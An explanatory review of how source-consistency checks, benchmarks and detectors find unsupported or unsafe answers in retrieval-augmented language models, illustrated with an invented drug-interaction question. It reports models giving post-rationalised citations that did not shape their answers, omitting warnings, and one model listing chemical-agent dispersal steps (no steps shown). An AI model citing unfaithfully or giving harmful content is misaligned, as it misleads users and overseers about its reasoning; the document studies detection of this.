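# Detecting unsafe reasoning in language model outputs through consistency with retrieved sources

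## What source checks compare, and what "unsafe" means

Many language models answer questions using documents that a search system retrieves for each question, and they cite those documents in the answer. A source check compares the answer, and sometimes the reasoning that precedes it, with the retrieved text, usually to find statements the documents don't support. The same comparison can help detect unsafe answers, but only for the kinds of answer where departing from good sources makes harm more likely.

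### Answering from retrieved documents

A language model can answer from information stored in its parameters during training, often called its parametric memory. This memory includes nothing after a cut-off date and no record of where a statement came from. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever first searches a collection, such as Wikipedia, a hospital's guidelines or the open web, for passages that look relevant to the user's question. It adds these passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model then writes its answer.

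In an invented example, a patient with kidney disease asks an assistant whether it is all right to combine drug A with drug B, but does not mention the disease. The retriever returns three passages. Passage 1, from a general prescribing guide, lists the combination as safe. Passage 2 is a newer warning against the combination for people with kidney disease. Passage 3 is about how to store drug B and is irrelevant to the question.

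The simplest systems retrieve sources once, before the model writes anything. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer systems that alternate between reasoning and searching, so that the results of one query shape the next. It also sorts systems by how tightly they tie the output to the evidence. With "best-effort" grounding, the retrieved passages are included in the input, but the model may ignore them or add details from memory. "Soft" grounding discourages unsupported statements through training rewards or revision. "Hard" grounding requires the system to support each claim, correct it or withhold it. All 13 main systems in the comparison use best-effort or soft grounding, so any of them can output an unsupported statement.

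### Citations and reasoning traces

A citation links a statement in the answer to one of the retrieved documents, usually by a number. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document gives Berlin as the capital, and another only praises the city's nightlife. If the model cites the nightlife document, a reader can check it and see that it doesn't support the answer. A citation of the other document would look correct even if the model had produced "Berlin" from memory and then cited a document that agreed.

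Wallat and colleagues separate citation correctness (the cited document supports the claim) from citation faithfulness (the document supports the claim and also influenced the model in producing it). They do this because a model can cite a supporting document that did not influence its claim, which they call post-rationalisation. Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, so their citations are unfaithful by design.

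A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. In systems that search as they reason, the trace has a regular layout. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout used by Search-R1, a model trained to search, as tagged blocks for thinking, the search query, the retrieved information and the answer. For the drug question, a trace might contain a thought that the interaction needs looking up, a query, the three passages, a thought that passage 1 answers the question, and then the answer.

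A trace gives a checker more to compare with the sources. But a trace is text the model generated, and it may not reflect the process that led to the answer.

### Four questions for a check

**Does the retrieved text support each claim?** The checker splits the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement, and looks for each one in the retrieved passages. A claim counts as supported, or grounded, if the passages state or imply it, whether or not it is true. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that a response can be correct without being grounded, and that a grounded response can be incorrect if the source is wrong. The checker then gives the answer a support score, which measures how far the retrieved text supports the answer's claims. In the simplest scheme, an answer with three supported claims out of four scores 0.75.

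**Does each reasoning step rest on retrieved text?** Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, label a reasoning step 1 if retrieved evidence supports its factual content and 0 if not. Zhou and colleagues also fail a thought that ignores the search result it follows. Suppose the trace for the drug question includes the thought that kidney patients need only halve the dose, a claim found in none of the three passages. If the final answer is just "yes", which passage 1 supports, checking only the answer will miss the unsupported thought.

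A missed conflict occurs when retrieved sources disagree on an important point and the output doesn't indicate this. *ARCagent* (2026) deals with clinical questions about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), where official guidelines contradict one another. Standard RAG returns the most relevant passage without flagging that another authority disagrees. To detect a missed conflict, a checker has to compare the retrieved passages with each other before checking the answer.

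An answer that reports a conflict between sources may still give bad advice. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on conflicting documents. The model that acknowledged contradictions most often also made dangerous recommendations most often.

Comparing an answer with its cited source cannot show whether the source influenced the answer, since a faithful citation looks the same as a post-rationalised one, which is added to support an answer the model reached without it. Researchers have to change the sources and see whether the answer changes too. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) report in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that roughly one in seven citations is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Post-rationalisation is not always harmful, because the answer may still be accurate, but it becomes dangerous when a cited guideline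 changes and the model keeps giving the old answer.

None of these covers whether a source is adequate for a particular user. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, suggest that readers of health information ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user and what they intend to do. Passage 1 exists and supports a "yes", but it is not adequate for a patient with kidney disease.

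### Harmful error and prohibited content

Researchers use "unsafe" for two different things. One is harmful error, meaning wrong or incomplete advice that could injure someone who follows it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied harmful error in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, using the World Health Organization's definitions of severity. An answer could do harm by recommending an inappropriate action (commission) or by leaving out an appropriate one (omission). Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

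*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes, also treats omission as the more common and more dangerous failure. It adds that most benchmarks check only whether the claims in an answer are correct.

The other meaning of "unsafe" is prohibited content, which is help with a request that the model should have refused. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines what an unacceptable response contains for each of its hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Its list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

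The two meanings can differ widely for medical advice. Under *AILuminate*, annotators disregard accuracy and look for a disclaimer, so they would pass "Yes, you can combine them, but check with a professional" even though it doesn't mention kidneys. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, has a broader category for specialised advice. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of 17 such lists, reports that the category is defined as responses that contain specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Read literally, this includes even a careful answer that quotes the kidney warning. A harm label (a judgement that an output is safe or unsafe, made independently of the support score) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning the labellers used.

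A source check is more likely to catch harmful errors than prohibited content. An invented dose or a misquoted guideline conflicts with the retrieved text or goes beyond it, and the comparison can detect that. But if the collection contains dangerous information, an answer that repeats it accurately gets a perfect support score.

For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in ordinary Wikipedia articles and put them to five open models. With no documents, the models gave the correct harmful answer to between 6% and 26% of the questions, depending on the model. With the relevant article in the input, they did so for between 41% and 91%. The additional answers agree with their source, so a support checker would be unlikely to flag them.

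A check might still catch some prohibited content by accident. In one of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's examples, the model Qwen-2.5-7B received documents that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Its output acknowledged the gap but still listed steps for dispersing a chemical agent. A support checker should flag those steps, but only because the documents don't support them, and it would flag harmless unsupported steps for the same reason. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left medical and legal advice out of their benchmark because they considered it too dependent on context, so their results provide evidence about prohibited content but very little about harmful error.

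### One question, four answers

Support and safety can vary independently, which gives four kinds of answer to the patient's question.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Usually yes, but a newer warning advises against it for people with kidney disease." Passages 1 and 2 support this. | "Yes, you can take them together." Passage 1 supports this; the answer is silent on passage 2. |
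| **Unsupported** | "A pharmacist can tell you whether the two suit you. Ask before combining them." No passage mentions a pharmacist. | "Yes, as long as you keep drug B under 600 mg a day." No passage gives a dose. |

The invented dose is the easy case because both a support check and a safety review would flag it. Similar errors appeared in tests of *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical RAG assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. One of the candidate models, Gemma 3n, contradicted the passages in its input 91 times, compared with 51 for the newer Gemma 4. The developers link this weakness to the dangerous answers Gemma 3n gave in tests of the whole system.

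The plain "yes" is harder to catch because everything in it is supported and its fault is an omission. A checker that goes through the answer claim by claim never gets to passage 2, since no claim leads there. Clinicians would take the omission seriously. On the five-point harm scale in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), leaving out a caveat that is essential given the patient's other conditions or medicines gets the second-worst score, and only recommending a directly contraindicated treatment scores worse.

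Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this blind spot in clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and had language models score each note against the transcript of the consultation. They graded each judge on whether it scored the flawed note lower, with 0.5 expected from random guessing. Across eight judge designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

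Rewording the instructions did not make detection usable. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but only partly. For the drug question, the same procedure would start from the kidney warning and look for it in the answer. That may well be harder, because a good answer leaves out most of what a retriever returns, such as the storage advice in passage 3, and the checker would have to work out which omissions matter.

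A supported answer can also be unsafe because its source is bad. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that when Qwen Chat cited at least one non-credible source, around 60% of the facts in the response rested on such sources. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) presents a technique for making answers follow retrieved text more closely, and warns that the technique may amplify harmful or incorrect content if someone has polluted the collection being searched.

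The referral to a pharmacist has the opposite problem, since a support check would flag it even though it is sensible advice. *MAM-AI* reports a similar problem with Lynx, a model that judges whether an answer is faithful to its context. At first, 27 of the Gemma 4 answers that Lynx failed were refusals. A new prompt, meant to stop the model from deflecting questions, cut these to 7, but failures for unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. A pass rate does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure, which carry quite different risks for a patient.

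Cautious answers can also be unsafe. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary adviser who always recommends doing nothing, and this advice had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Sending the patient to a pharmacist is safe here because a short wait would do little harm.

Whether a support score can be used to detect harm depends on how often real outputs are supported but unsafe, or unsupported but safe. If both kinds of answer are rare, the score is good enough. If they are common, even a perfect support checker will miss harmful answers and flag safe ones.

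### Counting hits and misses

Suppose experts label 100 answers and find 20 unsafe and 80 acceptable. The base rate, meaning the share of unsafe answers before any detector is applied, is 20%. A support checker then flags every answer that contains an unsupported claim. It flags 16 of the unsafe answers because they contain invented claims, and misses the other 4 because they only omit a warning. It also flags 8 acceptable answers that include unsupported advice to ask a pharmacist.

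| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of bad outputs that the detector flags | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of acceptable outputs that the detector flags | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are in fact bad | 16 of 24, or 67% |

Precision also depends on the base rate, and it drops when bad outputs are rare. (Wu and colleagues use "recall" for something else, the share of needed actions that an answer includes.)

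Suppose the same checker is run on different answers. Of the 20 unsafe ones, 4 contain invented claims and the other 16 omit a warning. The checker still finds every unsupported claim, and its false positive rate is still 10%, but its recall for harm falls to 20% (4 of 20) and its precision to 33% (4 of 12).

Most checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an output. A lower threshold usually catches more bad outputs but also raises more false alarms. This trade-off can also differ between methods. In the study of clinical notes by Fox and colleagues, one method found 24.6% of the notes with omissions at a false positive rate of 2.7%, and another found 36.9% at a rate of 6.2%.

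AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad output above a random acceptable one. Google's teaching page *roc and auc* gives the example of a spam filter, which always ranks a spam email above a legitimate one at an AUROC of 1.0 and does no better than a coin flip at 0.5. Suppose two bad answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable answers have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one acceptable answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

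An AUROC can be interpreted only relative to the labels used to compute it. If "bad" means unsupported, a high AUROC shows that the detector finds unsupported answers. Measuring how well it detects harm requires recomputing the AUROC with harm labels, and the result can be very different. For example, suppose a perfect support checker scores the four answers to the drug question, giving both unsupported answers the same high suspicion score and both supported answers the same low one. Its AUROC for missing support is 1.0. For harm, pairing each unsafe answer with each safe one gives four pairs. The checker ranks one pair correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties on the other two. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC for harm is 0.5.

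## Support checkers tested against human labels

Real support checkers, unlike the perfect one in the last example, miss some unsupported claims and flag some supported ones. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask people to read answers alongside their sources and mark the unsupported parts, then compare those labels with the checker's output.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A typical checker starts by splitting the answer into claims, usually with a language model. Each claim has to make sense alone, because the checker compares it with the sources separately. For example, "they should halve it" has to become "people with kidney disease should halve the dose of drug B". *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the answer one sentence at a time and keeps negations, quantities, dates and words like "may", since losing one of these can change whether the sources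 support the claim. The model that splits the answer doesn't see the sources, so they can't affect how it words the claims. A checker can split a reasoning trace in the same way.

Next, the checker picks the passages to compare with each claim. A judge that reads a long set of sources all at once can overlook a subtle contradiction, so RT4CHART cuts the text into overlapping windows of 25 sentences and compares every claim with every window. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) instead run a new search of a medical guidelines database for each claim and retrieve the seven most similar passages. The model may not have had some of these passages when it wrote the answer. This suits a checker meant to catch false statements, but it no longer tests whether the answer follows from the sources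 the model was given.

The checker then scores each pair of claim and passage, using either an entailment model or a language model judge. An entailment model is a fairly small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and it returns a number. MiniCheck is a common choice. A language model judge receives the claim, the passage and instructions, and writes a verdict. RT4CHART uses GPT-4o mini to judge each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless (the text neither supports the claim nor conflicts with it).

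Checking windows separately can fail when the evidence for a claim is spread across more than one window. Yu and colleagues give the example of an answer about a software company's free trial. The source has four sentences: only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension; only new users who have verified their identity are eligible; the trial lasts 14 days; and eligible users may request one extension of seven days. In this example, each window holds two sentences.

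| Claim in the answer | Verdict from the windows | Verdict from the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers all users | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Users don't need to verify their identity | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by 7 days | Baseless | Entailed |
| The trial comes with priority email support | Baseless | Baseless |

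The fourth claim depends on three sentences, and no window contains them all. RT4CHART therefore has the judge reread the whole text for each claim before deciding on a verdict.

### Combining the scores

The last step turns the claim scores into one score for the answer. Suppose an assistant answers the drug question with three claims, and an entailment model scores each from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported).

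| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| A general prescribing guide lists the combination as safe. | 0.97 |
| Drug B keeps best in a cool, dry place. | 0.95 |
| With kidney disease, the limit for drug B is 600 mg a day. | 0.06 |

The mean is 0.66, so a checker that flags answers with a mean below 0.5 passes this one, even though its only claim about kidney disease is invented. Adding two more sentences about storage, each scoring 0.95, would raise the mean to 0.78. The minimum is 0.06 in both cases, so a checker that applies the same threshold to the minimum flags the answer.

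RAGAS, a widely used tool, computes the share of an answer's statements that the sources support. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as unfaithful when its RAGAS score fell below 50%. The answer above scores 67%, so it would pass. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if even one claim is contradicted or baseless.

Taking the minimum makes longer answers more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 14% of fully supported answers with three claims (1 − 0.95³) and 40% of those with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that flags an answer when the share of bad fragments exceeds an adjustable tolerance. At zero tolerance, one bad fragment is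 enough. At 40%, every sound answer passed, but only about 73% of the answers that passed were sound.

Taking the minimum also treats all unsupported claims alike, so the advice to ask a pharmacist counts against an answer as much as the invented dose does.

### How RAGTruth and HaluBench got their labels

Most of the results below use *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 model responses that people have checked against their sources. The responses come from six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and nightlife venues from a structured record and customer reviews.

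Two annotators read each response and marked every stretch of text (or "span") that the sources didn't support. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error and 78.8% of the time on where it was. A third reviewer looked at the cases where they differed considerably. In one example, 3D ultrasound gives its best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy according to the source, but the response gave the range as 20 to 32 weeks. At least one error appeared in 43.1% of the responses.

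The annotators counted statements that were probably true but missing from the sources as errors, and tagged them so that other researchers could treat them differently. They also counted it as an error if a restaurant's record left the Wi-Fi field blank and the model wrote that there was no Wi-Fi.

The annotators also missed many spans. When a later team rechecked 408 of the responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues call this subset RAGTruth++, and they then relabelled the full test set. A language model flagged 1,546 responses where its label differed from the original, and two authors reviewed those. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many flawed responses as the old ones.

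A detector scored against the original labels can therefore be penalized for finding real errors. The new labels may also be biased, because people re-examined only the cases that a language model had picked out, and RT4CHART also relies on a language model's judgement. However, Yu and colleagues inspected 70 of the remaining cases, and more than 98% of those labels were correct.

HaluBench, which Ravi and colleagues built to test their detector Lynx, has about 15,000 examples, including questions on medicine and finance. Four of its six source datasets had no unfaithful answers, so GPT-4o made some by changing correct answers as little as possible. Expert annotators checked 200 examples from these four datasets and agreed with 94% of the labels. For another benchmark, HalluRAG, GPT-4o assigned the labels and people verified them, according to *LUMINA* (2025).

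Altered answers are cheap to produce, but Niu and colleagues warn that artificial errors can differ substantially from the ones models make naturally. The base rate is artificial as well, since in the four altered datasets half the answers are bad. And Lynx learned partly from answers altered by the same method, so its score on HaluBench says less about how it would do on real mistakes. (Lynx is no longer a current product. Patronus AI's *Research paper* page lists it as retired.)

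### How well claim-by-claim checking does

Yu and colleagues report precision, recall and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. These are some of their results on RAGTruth++, where an answer is "bad" if it has at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
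| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked once about the whole answer | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| Vectara, a commercial support scorer | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| LettuceDetect, a trained model that marks unsupported words | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 |

The headline result is an 83% improvement in F1, from 0.424 for Vectara to 0.776 for RT4CHART. This comparison leaves out the second row, which Yu and colleagues treat as a variant of their own system. Most of the gain remains when a single prompt asks GPT-4o mini to read the sources and the answer and list the errors. Splitting the answer into claims helps much more with locating the errors. F1 for overlap between the marked text and the annotators' spans is 0.404 for RT4CHART and 0.081 for the single prompt.

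LettuceDetect's low recall may partly reflect its training. It learned from RAGTruth's original labels, which left most of these errors unmarked.

On the relabelled full test set, RT4CHART reached an F1 of 0.845, compared with 0.724 for Vectara. Rereading the whole text did not change F1 on this set, although it raised F1 from 0.740 to 0.776 on RAGTruth++. Replacing the judge, GPT-4o mini, with GLM-4.7 had a larger effect. Recall on the full set rose to 0.992, but precision fell to 0.663, so about a third of the flags were false alarms.

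### Reading a model's internal activity

The checkers described so far use only text. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unsupported or false output, covers three other families: methods that compare several sampled answers, methods that use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and methods that read the model's internal state. Several recent detectors for answers based on retrieved documents also read the model's internal state.

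**Attention.** As a model writes each word, it computes attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use these weights to score support for clinical summaries. For each generated word, they average the weights over all the model's layers and attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own weights), add up the averages for each source sentence, and keep the largest total. This total is high when the model focused on one source sentence and low when its attention was spread thinly, which they take as a sign of missing support. They combine the totals for the words in a sentence to get the sentence's score.

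They tested this on summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. For Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, the AUROC was 0.586, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A much simpler baseline, which measures how similar each summary sentence is to the closest source sentence, reached 0.697. The 0.586 also overstates performance, because it is the best result from six ways of combining the word scores.

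For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with medical training, the attention score reached 0.767 and the baseline 0.764. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of its sentences raised the share of faithful ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. Yan and colleagues credit the medical training for the better result, but they tested only one model of each kind, so other differences between the models could explain it. The labels came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 100 sentences checked manually, so these figures measure agreement with another model more than agreement with people.

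**Reasoning graphs.** Hu and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a word the model generated and works backwards through the layers, dividing the credit for that word among the earlier words while keeping the total constant. They group the words into fragments, drop the fragments that carry little meaning, and build a graph that links each remaining fragment of the answer to the earlier fragments that contributed most to it.

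In these graphs, unsupported fragments tend to depend more on the model's own preceding text than on the sources. A small trained model then classifies each fragment of the answer as supported or unsupported, based on that fragment and the ones linked to it. On RAGTruth answers from two Llama models, F1 was 76.6% and 81.8%, compared with 73.5% and 75.9% for an earlier detector that used the same kind of attribution without the graph. The method is slow because it traces every generated word back through the model.

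Both approaches need access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer, which rules out models that are available only through a company's interface. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, get around this by having a second model, the observer, read the sources, the question and the finished answer. The observer writes nothing. Inside it, each word has a hidden state at each layer, which is a long list of numbers representing the word in its context. The method averages the hidden states of the answer's words at a middle layer and compresses the result to 512 numbers, *x*. A linear probe then computes

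P(unsupported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where *w* contains one weight for each number and *b* is a constant. Training sets these values using 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses. Without the compression (or an equivalent restraint on the weights), the probe fits its training examples almost perfectly and does worse on new ones.

Across four observers, AUROC on the RAGTruth test set ranged from 0.879 for the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, to 0.894 for the largest, with 14 billion. Averaging the best probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised AUROC to 0.924, from 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone.

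Asking the observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported worked much worse, with AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. Rathmayr and colleagues used one untuned prompt for all four observers, so better prompts might narrow the gap. MiniCheck scored 0.663 on the same responses, but it judged each response as a whole, so this result doesn't show how well an entailment model can check individual claims.

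### Why pooling inflates the score

The 0.924 comes from ranking all 2,700 test responses together, and Rathmayr and colleagues point out that this makes the task easier. Error rates in the test set range from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B, so a detector can score higher by distinguishing kinds of response, without finding any errors.

Suppose models A and B each write 100 answers, of which 10 of A's and 50 of B's are bad. A detector responds only to style and gives all of B's answers a higher suspicion score than A's. Within either model's answers, its scores are no better than chance at separating bad from good, so its AUROC is 0.5. When the two sets are pooled, its AUROC rises to 0.74 because most of the bad answers come from B and most of the good ones from A.

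The effect in *Grounding Probes* is much smaller. The blended detector's AUROC averages 0.901 when computed separately for each of the three tasks, and 0.896 when computed separately for each of the six models that wrote the responses. The probe alone averages 0.859 across tasks, compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. These averages indicate better than pooled figures how well the detector would work within a single application.

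A second problem is that the probe's F1 drops when bad responses are rare. At its default threshold, F1 falls from 0.763 overall to about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where only about one in ten is bad. Anyone using the probe on a model that seldom makes mistakes would need to choose a new threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how many bad responses the probe would catch at a tolerable false positive rate such as 1%.

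The probe is also less reliable outside its training data. On HaluEval, a different benchmark, it scored between 0.837 and 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. All the RAGTruth responses come from 2023 models, and Rathmayr and colleagues make no claim about medicine, law or finance. Since the training and test labels both follow RAGTruth's original annotation, the probe may have learned some of the patterns in that annotation, including its omissions.

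On the two OpenAI models used to test it, the blended detector averages 0.865, while *LUMINA*, an earlier detector that reads internal activity, averages 0.857. The difference is well within the margin of error, and Rathmayr and colleagues don't claim to beat *LUMINA*. The observer's practical advantage is that it works on answers from any model.

### Fact-checking medical answers

Vladika and colleagues applied claim-by-claim checking to medicine, with medically trained raters. GPT-4o uses the guidelines to answer a question, then splits its answer into "atomic facts", with a median of seven per answer. It labels each fact true or false using newly retrieved passages, rewrites the false ones in up to three rounds, and then rewrites the answer. The question also counts as a source, because the checker would otherwise reject correct statements about the patient, whom no guideline mentions.

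The raters judged whether each true-or-false verdict was right and whether the final answer was better than the first.

| Question set | Questions | False facts caught | Rejected facts that were false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
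| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The system caught 78% of the false facts in the set used to tune it and about half of those in the other sets. Increasing the number of worked examples in its prompts from none to four raised the share caught in the tuning set from 44% to 78%, but lowered precision by about a third. Vladika and colleagues accepted the lower precision because the rewriting step can dismiss a false alarm, whereas a missed error stays in the answer.

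The paper's summary gives a detection rate of up to 80% for hallucinations, which it counts separately from other inaccuracies. The 80% is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning set. With GPT-4o, the rates were 50%, 38%, 25% and 0% across the four sets. All of these rates are based on very few cases. In the second set, hallucinations made up 2% of 404 facts, or about eight, so a rate of 38% means the system found roughly three.

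These labels are more directly related to harm than RAGTruth's, because a false statement about cancer treatment can injure someone, but they still don't record how serious each error was. Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the answers to the tuning questions for medical harmfulness, with scores reported out of 100. The averages barely changed after fact-checking, from 95 to 94 for GPT-4o and from 94 to 95 for MedGemma. These averages can't show whether the answers with rejected facts were the harmful ones.

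### Right answers with missing citations

A checker can also raise a false alarm because the model cited too little. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) give the example of a question asking when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One retrieved document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The answer "28 March 2004" is correct, and the retrieved documents support it. But if the model cites only the report of the coup, its citations don't establish that Kinshasa is the capital.

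Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence. For the questions each model answered correctly, they measured what share of the necessary documents it cited. When one document was enough, models with more than 3 billion parameters nearly always cited it. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the necessary documents and Llama-3.3-70B cited 49.1%. Models mostly cited the document that contained the answer word for word and were more likely to omit those that supplied earlier steps.

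The same thing could happen with medical advice. One passage might say which class of medicines drug B belongs to, and another might warn kidney patients against that class. A model that cites only the warning gives good advice, but its citation doesn't show that the warning applies to drug B.

A checker that compares the answer only with its cited documents would flag this advice as unsupported. A checker that uses everything retrieved could pass the advice if it can combine evidence from several passages. Automatic citation checkers often can't do this. Their accuracy can drop to around 50% in complex cases, which is partly why Buchmann and Gurevych relied on known evidence.

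### What the labels record

A high score on these benchmarks shows that a detector agrees with annotators about support. It is little evidence that the detector catches harmful errors, partly because of the answers' subject matter. In RAGTruth, 4,254 of the 7,664 flawed responses (56%) describe restaurants and nightlife venues. An invented claim that a restaurant takes credit cards counts as an error, just as an invented dose would. Niu and colleagues separate "evident" errors from "subtle" ones by how plainly the text departs from its source, but a subtle change to a dose could do far more damage than an evident mistake about parking.

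The labels also don't cover omissions. RAGTruth's annotators mark spans of text in the response, and a missing warning leaves no text to mark. Under their rules, the plain "yes" to the patient with kidney disease would count as a clean answer, and a detector that flagged it would be scored as giving a false positive.

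## Reasoning traces labelled step by step

Most of the checkers in the last section looked only at finished answers, which can be right even when the reasoning behind them is wrong. Suppose a trace includes an invented rule that drug B is dangerous for everyone over 60, so the assistant advises a 70-year-old with kidney disease against the combination. The advice is right for this patient only by luck, and the same rule would lead to bad advice for others.

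A sound trace can also end in a bad answer. The trace might correctly note the kidney warning in passage 2, and the assistant might still reply "Yes, you can take them together." The finished answer alone has no text about the warning to check, but the trace mentions it, so a reader can see that the answer left it out.

### A support score for each step

SeekBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues for search agents such as Search-R1, labels reasoning steps 0 or 1. A judge receives the question, the search results the agent had at that point and one reasoning step. It lists the factual statements in the step and looks for text in the results that supports each one in the same or nearly the same words. The step gets a 1 only if every statement has such support. A step that makes no factual statement, such as "I'll search for interactions next", gets a 0.

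The score for a trace is the mean of its labels. If trace *i* has *T* reasoning steps and *G* is the label of each step, then

score of trace *i* = (*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*_T) / *T*,

and the agent's score, which Shao and colleagues call its reasoning quality index, is the mean over all its traces.

They also split the score by type of step and by quality of evidence. The types of step are synthesis (drawing a conclusion from the search results), planning (deciding what to do next) and assessment (working out what is still unknown). Evidence gets one point if it is clear and another if it seems to contain the answer. Evidence with two points is rated good, with one point partial, and with none poor.

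Here is an invented trace for the drug question. The first search returns only the passage on storage, and the second returns passages 1 and 2.

| Step | Type | Evidence so far | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I should look up whether drugs A and B interact." | Planning | Poor (nothing yet) | 0 |
| "Drug B should be kept cool and dry, but I still don't know about drug A." | Assessment | Partial | 1 |
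| "I'll search the prescribing guides." | Planning | Partial | 0 |
| "A general prescribing guide lists the combination as safe." | Synthesis | Good | 1 |
| "With kidney disease, halving the dose is enough." | Synthesis | Good | 0 |

The trace scores 2/5, or 0.4. By type, it scores 0 for planning, 1 for assessment and 0.5 for synthesis. By evidence, it scores 0 when the evidence is poor and 0.5 when it is partial or good. Weighting the evidence scores by the share of steps at each level gives the same total, (1/5 × 0) + (2/5 × 0.5) + (2/5 × 0.5) = 0.4. Splitting the score by evidence helps to distinguish agents that find little evidence from agents that find good evidence and then ignore it.

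Every trace counts equally, regardless of length. If the same agent also produced a two-step trace with both steps supported, its score would be (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7, even though only four of its seven steps (57%) were supported.

The example also shows why a low score is hard to interpret as a warning of harm. The two plans and the invented dosing rule all score 0, but only the rule could injure anyone.

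### How search agents scored

Three experts labelled more than 1,800 steps in 190 traces. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the experts nearly as well (0.73), so Shao and colleagues used it to label another 28,493 traces. These came from Qwen-2.5-7B, with and without worked examples in its prompt, and from four agents trained to search by reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. The questions came from seven general-knowledge datasets.

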